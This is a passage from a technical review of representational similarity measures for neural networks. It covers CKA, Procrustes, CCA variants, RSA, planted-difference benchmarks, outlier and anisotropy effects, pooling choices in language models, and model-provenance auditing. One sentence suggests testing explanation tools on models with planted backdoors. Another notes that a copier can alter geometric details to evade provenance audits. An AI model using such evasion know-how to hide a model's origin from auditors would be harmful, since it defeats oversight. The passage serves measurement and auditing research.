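Positive conclusions need assumptions about the networks. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task without redundant units, and a linear map relates them at two adjacent layers, their individual units must match up to scale. They conclude that for hard tasks the choice of measure matters much less than the debate suggests. But they also show that duplicated units can give two networks a low raw RSA score even when their essential units match exactly. They propose merging duplicates and giving each essential unit equal weight before comparing. An auditor would first have to identify the essential units, and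 a commercial language model may have many redundant ones. Experiments are needed to determine how far real networks depart from these assumptions and how often they differ in ways that a given measure ignores.

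## Tests in which the true difference between models is known

There is no outside standard for the correct similarity of two networks, so researchers test similarity measures on networks whose differences they created themselves. They delete part of a layer, train one network on false labels, or train two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and then check how the measure responds. A good measure is sensitive, meaning its score changes when something important changes, and specific, meaning its score doesn't change otherwise.

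The researcher still has to decide what counts as important. Most tests use function, meaning what a network outputs or what a probe can read from one of its layers. Khaous and Wisniewski instead used the known acoustic arrangement of vowels. Similarity measures often fail to reflect function, and they fail in different ways.

### Deleting parts of a layer

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt set out this approach in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) and applied it mainly to BERT, a Google language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 units. They compared CKA, Procrustes and PWCCA, a form of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity.

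The specificity test used five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Such models make very similar predictions, so layer 7 of one ought to resemble layer 7 of the other. According to PWCCA, the two seventh layers were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, with the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or 10 of its own network. With Procrustes, this held only for layers four or five steps away from layer 7.

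The sensitivity test deleted principal components, the directions along which a layer's vectors vary, starting with those that account for the least variation. A deletion counted as detectable once the damaged layer was further from the intact one than the same layers of two models trained from different random seeds are from each other. A linear probe for the sentiment of film reviews was 80 per cent accurate on BERT's intact last layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

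| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

An analyst could delete all but about 23 of a layer's 768 components before the layer differed more from the original, as measured by CKA, than a retrained copy does.

The formulas explain the order. Let σ₁, σ₂, … be the singular values of a centred layer, so that each σ² is proportional to the variance along one principal direction. Comparing the layer with a copy that keeps only some of these directions gives

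CKA = √( Σ σ⁴ over kept directions / Σ σ⁴ over all )

Procrustes overlap = √( Σ σ² over kept directions / Σ σ² over all )

average CCA = number of directions kept / number of directions in all

The Procrustes overlap s is computed on matrices scaled to size 1, so the squared distance is 2 − 2s. In the CCA line, each deleted direction counts as a correlation of zero. If an analyst leaves them out instead, the average correlation is 1, because the remaining directions match perfectly.

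Suppose a layer has 100 directions, where the first has a variance of 10 and the other 99 have a variance of 0.1 each. If those 99 are deleted, the similarity between the original layer and the edited one is 0.995 by CKA, 0.71 by Procrustes overlap and 0.01 by average CCA. The CKA score is the most sensible of the three if the deleted directions were noise, but the least sensible if they encoded the sentence's grammar.

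Ding and colleagues then replaced the pass mark with a correlation. They collected networks that varied in some respect, picked the most accurate as a reference, and tested whether networks that differed more from it in accuracy also differed more from it according to the measure. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings agreed perfectly.

| What varies | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
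|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that share words but not meaning | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

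The results in the third row undermine the specificity test. They cover 100 copies of BERT that started from the same pretrained model and had similar accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs. On the misleading pairs, their accuracy ranged from zero to nearly 60 per cent. All three measures partly tracked these differences in accuracy, even though the researchers had computed the representations on ordinary pairs only. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed, which had looked like a fault, therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

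The last two rows matter more for comparing models from different developers, because these models differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning. No measure tracked accuracy well in those rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these sets for a measure to track it, or that two sources of variation are harder to handle than one.

### No measure wins every test

Procrustes came out of that study as the steadiest choice, but only three measures were in the main comparison. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests ask whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy, or in their outputs for individual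 inputs. Three others use groups of five models and ask whether models in the same group score as more similar than models from different groups:

- Label randomisation: the groups learned from labels that were correct, partly random or fully random.
- Shortcuts: the researchers added an artificial clue to the training inputs that gave away the label always, sometimes or only by chance.
- Augmentation: the groups saw different amounts of artificially altered training data.

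The sixth test asks whether layers that are further apart within a network score as less similar.

The measures give uneven results for BERT on film reviews. The Jaccard column shows the version of neighbour overlap that divides by the number of distinct neighbours. The two Procrustes columns differ only in whether the analyst first scales each centred matrix to size 1.

| Test | CKA | RSA | Jaccard | Procrustes, scaled | Procrustes, unscaled |
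|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | −0.23 | 0.17 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Label randomisation | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The values in the first two rows and the last row are correlations. The group tests use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation. A measure that scores pairs at random would get roughly the share of pairs in the same group, which is 0.44 with two groups of five and 0.17 with five groups of five.

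Scaling alone changes the label-randomisation result from 0.86 to 0.49. In a graph network, it changes the correlation with output differences from −0.18 to 0.63, so neither the scaled nor the unscaled version is better in every test. The size of a layer's activations evidently contains information about some planted differences and obscures others.

Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used, did best for images. How well a measure detects the same kind of difference can also depend on the network. CKA, RSA and Jaccard similarity all separated the shortcut groups perfectly in the image network ResNet18, but none scored above 0.64 in the language model BERT.

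PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly in this benchmark, although it had failed the layer test of Ding and colleagues. The results are compatible because the benchmark compares layers within one network, while the earlier test compared layers between networks trained from different random seeds. A claim that a measure "recovers layers" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these comparisons was made.

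### Behaviour and model families

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared image networks on 20 datasets. They trained a linear readout on each network's next-to-last layer and measured how closely each pair of networks agreed, including on which images they got wrong. They then correlated these behavioural similarities with the similarities given by each representational measure. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA. Linear predictivity fits an unrestricted linear map from one network's units to the other's and scores its predictions.

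The difference between trained and untrained networks may account for much of this ranking. The set included versions of four architectures with random weights, which behave very differently from trained networks. The three measures that agreed best with behaviour also best separated trained from untrained networks. Bo and colleagues quantify separation with d′, the gap between average similarity within groups and between groups, divided by the typical spread. On this separation, Procrustes had a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. A measure could do well in this test without being able to tell two good models apart, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not fully explore finer differences.

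A different criterion gives a different ranking. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, and again in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2026), asked which measures separate families of image models. A family shares an architecture and a training method, and all 35 models learned from the same collection of images. The later paper gives these average values of d′:

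| Measure | d′ between families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Soft matching pairs individual units across networks and can split one unit's weight among several partners. Measures that fit a map between networks separate model families less well as the map becomes more flexible, because a flexible map can remove the differences between families.

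The measure with the highest average can do worse than others on a particular comparison. In the 2025 results, RSA had the highest average but a d′ of only 1.79 between convolutional networks and transformers (the two main designs for image models) trained with labels. Procrustes had 3.22 for the same pair, so an analyst comparing those two groups would do better with Procrustes, even though it came third overall.

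Bo and Khosla worked on all of these studies, so the studies do not independently confirm one another. Together, they show a conflict between separating architectures and reflecting behaviour. In the behavioural study, the best behavioural measure separated architectures with a d′ of only 0.61. Architecture made little difference to what the networks did, so a measure that separates architectures well must largely reflect something other than behaviour. Such a measure is useful for identifying a model's family but misleading for predicting its errors.

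Wu and colleagues also combined all the measures with a method that repeatedly blends each model's similarities with those of its nearest neighbours, and d′ rose to 12.42. Part of the gain probably comes from smoothing, which reduces the spread that d′ divides by. The combined score for two models also depends on which other models are in the collection, which would be awkward in a dispute about only those two.

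### Moving a few points

The benchmarks mostly test differences that ordinary training produces. Researchers can also construct a change that preserves a network's function and measure how much the similarity score changes, as Davari and colleagues (2023) did for CKA. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that a few extreme outliers can make two perfectly aligned representations appear misaligned.

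The reason is that inner products grow with the square of distance. Suppose an analyst moves a share ε of a layer's points by a distance c, all in one direction that the layer did not use before. If the next layer gives that direction zero weight, every output of the network stays the same. Let R be the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the original points from their centre and p the layer's effective dimension. The original centred table of inner products has size nR²/√p, and the moved points add a table of size c²nε(1 − ε). The ratio of the two is

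a = ε(1 − ε) √p (c/R)²

and, for points picked at random from a large set, the CKA between the old and new layers is about 1/√(1 + a²).

CKA can fall close to zero when only 2 per cent of the points move and the other 98 per cent stay fixed. With an effective dimension of 50, CKA is 0.63 when those points move by three times R, 0.28 at five times R and 0.07 at ten times R.

Soares and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and on 10,000 image representations from a trained network. They moved 2 per cent of the points in random directions and compared each altered set with its original. As they moved the points farther, CKA and mutual k-NN both fell to nearly zero. The fall in mutual k-NN is surprising, because a few distant points should not change which of the other points are near each other.

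They trace the failure to the use of dot products to define "nearest". The dot product of an ordinary point x with an outlier o is ‖x‖‖o‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, so if the angle is below 90 degrees, a long enough outlier has a larger dot product with x than any ordinary point does. When outliers point in random directions, about half of them meet this condition. With 20 outliers, about ten therefore rank at the top of an ordinary point's neighbour list, and they fill the list if k is ten.

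With straight-line distance, the outliers would not be among any point's nearest neighbours. An ordinary point would lose only the 2 per cent of its neighbours that had moved away, and the score would stay near 0.96. Scaling every vector to length 1 also removes the advantage that longer vectors have. The weakness therefore comes from one setting of mutual k-NN, and readers cannot tell whether it applies when a paper reports only "mutual k-NN, k = 10".

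Soares and colleagues propose a triplet index, which is the share of comparisons of the form "is A closer to B than to C?" that have the same answer in both networks. Unrelated networks score about 0.5 whatever their width or the number of inputs, provided that ties are rare. If 980 of 1,000 points do not move, 94 per cent of triplets contain no moved point, so the index cannot fall below 0.94 however far the other 20 move.

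The experiment's comparison is not entirely fair, because the triplet index used straight-line distance while the other indices used dot products, but the bound holds for any distance. The triplet index also misses some changes. If four points lie on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, with D large, and the last moves to D + 1, every point still ranks the others in the same order. The triplet index therefore stays at 1, although one of the two clusters has shrunk by half. A companion index, which compares the distances of separate pairs, drops to 1/3 because two of its three comparisons become ties.

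The same paper reports a case with no planted difference, which is much harder to interpret. It compares three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CKA between the image and text representations fell from the medium to the large version, although accuracy rose from 68.1 to 75.4 per cent. Soares and colleagues count this as a failure of CKA and point to the large version's greater width. But extra width normally inflates ordinary CKA, and nobody knows independently whether the large version's geometry is better aligned.

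### Noise, dominant features and equivalent codes

Irrelevant activity can hide a shared solution, just as outliers can. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes this as a loophole when training a network to solve a task in a new way by penalising its similarity to an earlier network. If the penalty were CKA, the new network could keep the old solution and lower the similarity score by adding noise in unused dimensions.

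With linear predictivity, the effect of the noise depends on which network is used to predict the other. Suppose the old solution occupies ten dimensions, the networks process 1,000 inputs and the noise is strong. The old network predicts only about 10/1,000, or 1 per cent, of the noisy network's activity, but the noisy network predicts all of the old one's because it still contains the old solution. The researchers therefore penalised predictivity from the new network to the old. An analyst who averages the two directions, as some studies do, gets roughly 0.5 and can't tell from that score that one network contains the other.

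Ordinary training can produce a similar imbalance without any noise. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum of the inputs gives and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network got both right on every new input, and its last step treated both in the same way. Yet in the layer before that step, the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent.

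Measures that give more weight to high-variance properties then give a lopsided comparison. If a layer represents only two unrelated properties, and the easy one has 10 times the variance of the hard one, the layer's CKA is 10/√101, or 0.995, with a network that represents only the easy property and 0.10 with a network that represents only the hard one. The experiments found the same pattern with RSA. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks, even though the latter could not solve the hard tasks.

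Lampinen and colleagues give two main causes. Networks tend to learn easy properties first, and whatever a network learns first takes up more of the variance. Training the hard task first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a nonlinear property in several ways that no linear map can turn into one another.

Their example of the second cause is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs A and B is on. One network might have a unit for "A but not B" and another for "B but not A", and add them. A second network might have a unit for "A or B" and another for "A and B", and subtract the second from the first. Both networks give the right answer on all four possible inputs, but the first represents "neither" and "both" with identical vectors, while the second does so for "only A" and "only B". As a result, two networks that compute the same function have a CKA of 0.20,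 well below the 0.60 that random pairings of the four inputs would average.

Changing the measure does not easily solve this. Treating every direction equally, as CCA does, would give more weight to the hard property but also to noise. In the two-property network, all but two dimensions of the layer are irrelevant to the output.

In the examples so far, one network has something that the other lacks, or computes the answer by different steps. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found that the score can change even when the two codes are the same except for their starting angle. For example, four units could encode a compass bearing, each responding to half the circle and most strongly at its preferred bearing. Their preferred bearings are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can start at any offset φ. A linear readout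 can recover the bearing exactly at every offset.

The inner product between the responses to north and east is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 at an offset of 0 and 0.5 at an offset of 45 degrees. The CKA between these two versions on the four main compass points is 0.82. CKA is invariant to rotation, but this does not make the score 1, because each unit outputs zero for half the circle and turning the preferred bearings therefore does not rotate the activity vectors.

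The effect also appears in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. Pairs of networks with a larger difference in offset had lower CKA (a correlation of −0.91), but a network's offset had no clear relation to its reconstruction error (a correlation of 0.03).

Adding units can reduce this variation. If each unit still responds to half the circle, the normalised similarity of north and east varies over a range of (2/n) tan(π/n) for n units, where n is a multiple of four. The range is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But training sometimes left only four effective units, by aligning the units or silencing most of them, and the variation also returns when units have narrower responses. How much this affects large language models is unknown. The result also assumes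 that the task treats all angles alike. If north has a special meaning, the offset can matter to the network's function.

### When a measure should respond to more than function

Not all these cases are errors. Bo and colleagues argue that a large network can produce the same outputs through different internal arrangements, so a measure need not mirror behaviour exactly. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth say that sensitivity to the offset may be a flaw or an advantage, depending on the scientific goal. A researcher who wants to know whether single units have distinct roles needs a measure that responds to the offset. Even the variance imbalance matters in practice, because it affects how large a disturbance to the layer must be before the network's answer changes. Still, a low score alone does not show that two networks work differently.

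The best evidence of whether one model was derived from another may be features of representational geometry that a model's function does not determine. Two developers who train for the same task will get models that behave alike, so similar behaviour is little evidence of copying. A match in details that the task did not require is harder to explain without a common source, provided that unrelated models do not also show it. A mismatch is only weak evidence of independence, because someone who has copied a model can alter these details without harming how it functions.

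### From a planted difference to an untested model

When a measure fails a test with a planted difference, the result is easier to apply to a new model than a success would be. If CKA barely changes when most of BERT's components are removed, an auditor needs a positive reason to trust it with small components in other models. A success holds for the kind of network, layer and difference tested, and the gap between BERT and ResNet18 on shortcuts shows that it may be little evidence of how the measure will perform on another network. The language models in ReSi have up to 1.7 billion parameters, and all its tests except the one on layer order use the final hidden layer of models trained to classify. These conditions differ considerably from those in an audit of a chat model's middle layers.

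The ground truth built into these tests can be wrong. Klabunde and colleagues checked that their groups of models performed as intended, but they point out that two models with identical behaviour could still work differently inside. A measure that correctly separated those two would score lower. Tests based on probe accuracy also depend on the probe, which needs its own controls.

Ding and colleagues call their approach a counter-audit because it audits the tools used to audit models. They suggest extending it to models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misclassify certain inputs, to see whether a tool for explaining predictions reveals the backdoor. An auditor can apply the same idea to a particular model by making known changes to copies of it, such as fine-tuning them for increasing lengths of time, deleting components or adding noise. Comparing these copies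 with the original, using the same inputs, pooling and layers as in the real comparison, shows how large each kind of change must be before the similarity score changes.

Such a test shows what score a known cause produces, but an auditor has to infer an unknown cause from a score. Several causes can produce the same score, and an auditor can deliberately introduce only those that somebody has thought of. Lampinen and colleagues faced this limit even in their small networks, because they had to know in advance all the ways of computing a hard property to account for them.

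## Context, token weighting and normalisation in language models

Researchers usually test a similarity measure by fixing one way of turning inputs into vectors and varying the networks. Applying several ways of reading vectors to a single language model shows how much of a score comes from the procedure. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared how twelve models from six families arrange 21 emotions, such as "afraid", "calm" and "proud". When Jeong gave every model the same passages and took the vector at the last token, five of the families agreed closely, with RSA correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Jeong also compared two of the models with themselves under different procedures.

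| What differed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from passages the model read, or from stories it wrote | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings of the story procedure | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Weights stored with 16 bits or 8 bits | 0.215 | 0.527 |

The eight settings include the number of prompts, the token position, the layer, the chat formatting and the normalisation. Jeong gives one figure for all eight, so it is unclear which matters most.

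Llama 3.1 8B was far more similar to a different model, Llama 3.2 3B (0.92), than to its own 8-bit copy. This may be partly because the precision test used stories the models generated themselves. Once two copies produce a different word, their stories diverge, and the vectors then come from different texts. Even so, an auditor who runs one model at 8 bits to save memory and the other at 16 could easily mistake the resulting low similarity for a difference in origin.

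### The words around the input

Adding an instruction to a text changes what the model's vectors encode. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) clustered the vectors of 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They formed 28 clusters without using the labels, then used adjusted mutual information (AMI) to measure how well the clusters matched the labels. AMI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

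In Llama-3.2-1B, the best layer scored 0.106 when the input was only the comment, 0.171 when a prompt also asked the model to name the emotion, and 0.135 when that prompt also listed the 28 permitted labels. The right input depends on whether the question is how the model arranges comments when it is only reading them or when it is about to name an emotion.

Some results depend much less on context. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) clustered the vectors of 1,049 everyday items and compared the clusters with 34 human categories, such as birds and furniture. They tried eight sentence templates and four pooling rules on eight models and describe their results as robust to both choices. Averaging the vectors of the tokens in the item's name gave the most consistent scores.

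This robustness may not carry over to finer distinctions, because birds and furniture are easier to separate than nervousness and fear. The templates also differ less than they appear to. In a GPT-type model, text after a word cannot affect that word's vectors. Two of the eight templates are "This is a {word}." with and without a space at the end, and in five of the eight models they give the word identical vectors. To vary the context in a GPT-type model, an analyst has to change the words before the target.

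### Last token or mean

Pooling had a larger effect than the prompt in Iyer and colleagues' experiment. With the emotion prompt in place, they replaced the vector at the final position with an average over the comment's tokens. Agreement with the 28 labels fell from 0.171 to 0.045, and to 0.042 when the average covered the whole prompt. Agreement with four broad sentiment classes fell from 0.129 to 0.010 and 0.003, respectively. The best scores of the study's seven models, which have about 1 to 9 billion parameters, range from 0.171 to 0.213, so changing the pooling rule in one model moved its score on the 28 labels by three times the spread between models.

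The final position has an advantage here because the model has by then read the entire comment and the question, and is about to write its answer. An average over the comment includes tokens that came before the emotional part and contain no information about it. Iyer and colleagues ran the comparison only on the 1B model and do not claim that the final position is best for every model.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether models arrange colour names such as "dark green" similarly to CIE-LAB, a colour space whose distances approximate how different two colours look to people. The scores below are the highest CKA at any layer, for up to 1,000 English colour names.

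| Model | Mean of tokens | Maximum over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.223 | 0.206 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.215 | 0.201 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.211 | 0.195 | 0.237 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.152 | 0.234 |

Mistral ranks first and Qwen last with the mean, although all five models are within 0.03 of each other. With the last token, Qwen ranks second and Mistral fourth, and the top and bottom models are 0.21 apart. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the end of a sequence is unusually sensitive to token position and prompt format, and recommend using the mean or the maximum.

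Their explanation doesn't fit all of the table. Mistral's best last-token score comes from layer 0, the embedding layer, where attention has not yet mixed information between tokens, so the vector depends only on which token comes last. A low score at that layer must have another cause, such as how Mistral's tokeniser splits colour names or which position the code treated as last.

The mean works best when the model has generated the tokens itself. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, the researchers gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 picture captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and compared its vectors with those of an image model that had seen the pictures. Averaging the vectors over 128 generated tokens gave a debiased CKA of 0.410, higher than any single token. Averaging over the prompt's tokens gave only 0.184, about the same as the best single tokens near the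 prompt's end.

An analyst who compares two models using generated text must also choose what text each model processes, because each model writes something different. When Qwen3 processed text written by OLMo3-7B, its alignment with the pictures rose at first and then fell as the average included more tokens. The researchers suspect that OLMo3's mistakes, such as placing a Dublin power station in Canada, caused the fall. Giving both models the same text removes the difference in text, but the scores then depend on which model wrote it. OLMo3's vectors matched the pictures better when it processed Qwen3's text than when it processed its own.

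### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

In many language models, the vectors of unrelated words have a high cosine similarity, a property called anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that it came from very few dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they computed each dimension's share of the total and averaged it over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the dimension with the largest share, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. For comparison, they used GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector.

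| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of the largest dimension | Share of the largest three | Variation explained without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 99% |

The four language models have 768 dimensions each. Removing just one dimension from BERT's layer 11 almost completely changes which pairs of tokens count as similar. GPT-2 appears less sensitive in the last column, but removing its three largest dimensions lowers the figure from 82 to 23 per cent.

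These dimensions affected the models' behaviour much less than they affected similarity scores. Setting the dominant dimensions of the last layer to zero barely changed the words that GPT-2 and XLNet predicted, though the difference between the two effects was smaller in BERT. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. A mean over all tokens includes these unusual vectors, while a mean over content words leaves out the full stops and often the first token.

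Later work found dominant dimensions in many more models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) covers nineteen text encoders and shows, by removing these dimensions, that they cause the gap between cosine and rank-based measures. It also cites reports that single dimensions reach values in the thousands in large language models, and that removing BERT's outlier dimensions damaged the model. A dominant dimension may therefore be useful to the model.

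Anisotropy can also arise when all the vectors lie far from the origin in the same direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives the average vector of each distinct token in GPT-2 and Gemma-2. The distance from the origin to the centre of these averages grows with depth, from 35 to 379 in GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 in Gemma-2. In GPT-2, a typical token's distance from the centre is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer.

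This ratio, r, is enough to estimate the cosine of unrelated tokens. If their departures from the centre are at right angles to each other and to the centre's direction, then

cos ≈ 1 / (1 + r²)

which is 0.61 for r = 0.8 and 0.92 for r = 0.3. The second figure is close to the 0.89 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured in GPT-2's last layer.

The two descriptions call for different corrections. Subtracting the mean removes a common shift, but if a few dimensions also vary far more than the rest, they still dominate after centring. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the first description, a common shift, for output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score possible next words. It cites work showing that these vectors spread almost evenly around their centre and that the shift comes from Adam, the standard training algorithm. The vectors inside the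 layers may behave differently.

### Centring, standardising and scaling to unit length

Timkey and van Schijndel tested the corrections against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Dividing each centred dimension by its standard deviation was the most reliable correction, improving agreement with the ratings in nearly all layers of all four models. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks also helped throughout, though often by less. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions had exceptionally high variance. After correction, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, which undermined earlier claims that later layers retain less of a word's meaning.

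Without ratings, it is harder to judge whether centring helped. A common check is whether the average cosine between vectors falls. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring lowered the average cosine between cluster centres in the small language model Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002, which the paper calls consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions.

The drop does show that the centres shared a direction before. But the near-zero value afterwards is mostly arithmetic, as *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves. Centred vectors v₁, …, v_K add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

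0 = ‖Σ vₖ‖² = Σ ‖vₖ‖² + (the sum of all inner products between different vectors)

If the K vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine must therefore be −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. The average is the same whether the vectors are spread evenly or half point one way and half the opposite way. The paper withdraws a finding from its authors' earlier report for this reason.

The same arithmetic affects Jeong's choice of layer. For each model, Jeong centred the 21 emotion vectors and chose the layer with the lowest average cosine between them, treating it as the layer where the emotions are furthest apart. But no set of 21 vectors can have an average cosine below −1/20, and centred vectors of equal length always average exactly that. This rule can therefore select a layer because its vectors have similar lengths, even if the emotions are better separated in another layer.

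Centring can also make a comparison worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examines how a language model arranges 169 demographic groups, such as combinations of age and party, and compares the arrangement with survey data. The vectors were strongly anisotropic, with a median cosine distance of 0.10. Centring raised the correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301 when all groups were pooled. But it lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group the researchers checked, by 0.080 for age and party, 0.036 for education and income, and 0.039 for race and religion. They did not centre, because they were studying differences within a type. Subtracting the overall mean does not remove any direction that groups of one type share, so an analyst studying such differences might instead subtract each type's own mean.

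A correction also has to be applied to the vectors themselves, before the distances are computed. The least typical model in Jeong's study, the base version of Gemma-3 1B, had an anisotropy of 0.997 and a correlation of about 0.20 with every other model, whatever its family. Rescaling its list of distances to match the other models' range cannot change these correlations, because a correlation does not depend on the scale or average of either list. Jeong recommends publishing each model's anisotropy next to its scores and treating comparisons as unreliable when it exceeds 0.95.

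Scaling to unit length matters most before pooling. Suppose two unrelated texts have ten tokens each. Both begin with the same token, whose vector has length 3,000. The other tokens' vectors have length 100 and are at right angles to each other and to the first. The cosine between the two texts' averages is 0.99. It falls to 0.10 if the analyst first scales every token's vector to length 1, and to 0 if the analyst instead leaves out the first token. Scaling the averages to length 1 afterwards would not change the cosine.

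### Does Python sit at the centre of code models?

The combined effects of pooling, anisotropy and normalisation are central to a dispute about code models, language models trained largely on program code. Some researchers have suggested that these models organise other programming languages around Python, much as multilingual models seem to organise human languages around English. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, argue that the evidence for Python's central role comes from differences in program length.

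Their argument starts from a simple model of anisotropy in which each token's vector is a shared vector μ plus independent noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The noise in one token has a squared length of about σ²d. Averaging over n tokens leaves μ unchanged but reduces the squared length of the noise to about σ²d/n.

Now take two unrelated texts of m and n tokens. Their noise vectors are nearly at right angles to μ and to each other, so the inner product of the two averages is about ‖μ‖². Their squared lengths are about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/m and ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n. Dividing the inner product by the lengths gives

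expected cosine ≈ 1 / √( (1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n) ), with ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

Longer texts therefore look more alike, regardless of their content. With ‖μ‖ = 10, σ = 1 and d = 4,096, ρ is 41. Two unrelated texts of 100 tokens each then have an expected cosine of 0.71. If one of them has only 30 tokens, the expected cosine is 0.55.

Mitra and Kumar then examined 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They defined Python proximity as Python's similarity to another language minus the average similarity of the remaining languages to that language. They tried to predict proximity from three properties of each problem: the ratio of the shortest solution's token count to the longest's, differences in the depth of the programs' syntax trees, and the share of tokens in common. In the table, R² is the share of variation in proximity that the three properties together explain.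 The coefficient is the change in proximity, in standard deviations, when the length ratio rises by one standard deviation.

| Model | Measure | R² | Coefficient of length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Mean-pooled cosine | 0.72 | +0.86 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | Mean-pooled cosine | 0.75 | +0.88 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Mean-pooled cosine | 0.67 | +0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Mean-pooled cosine | 0.53 | +0.74 |
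| CodeLlama-7B | RV coefficient | 0.30 | +0.51 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Linear CKA | 0.13 | −0.37 |

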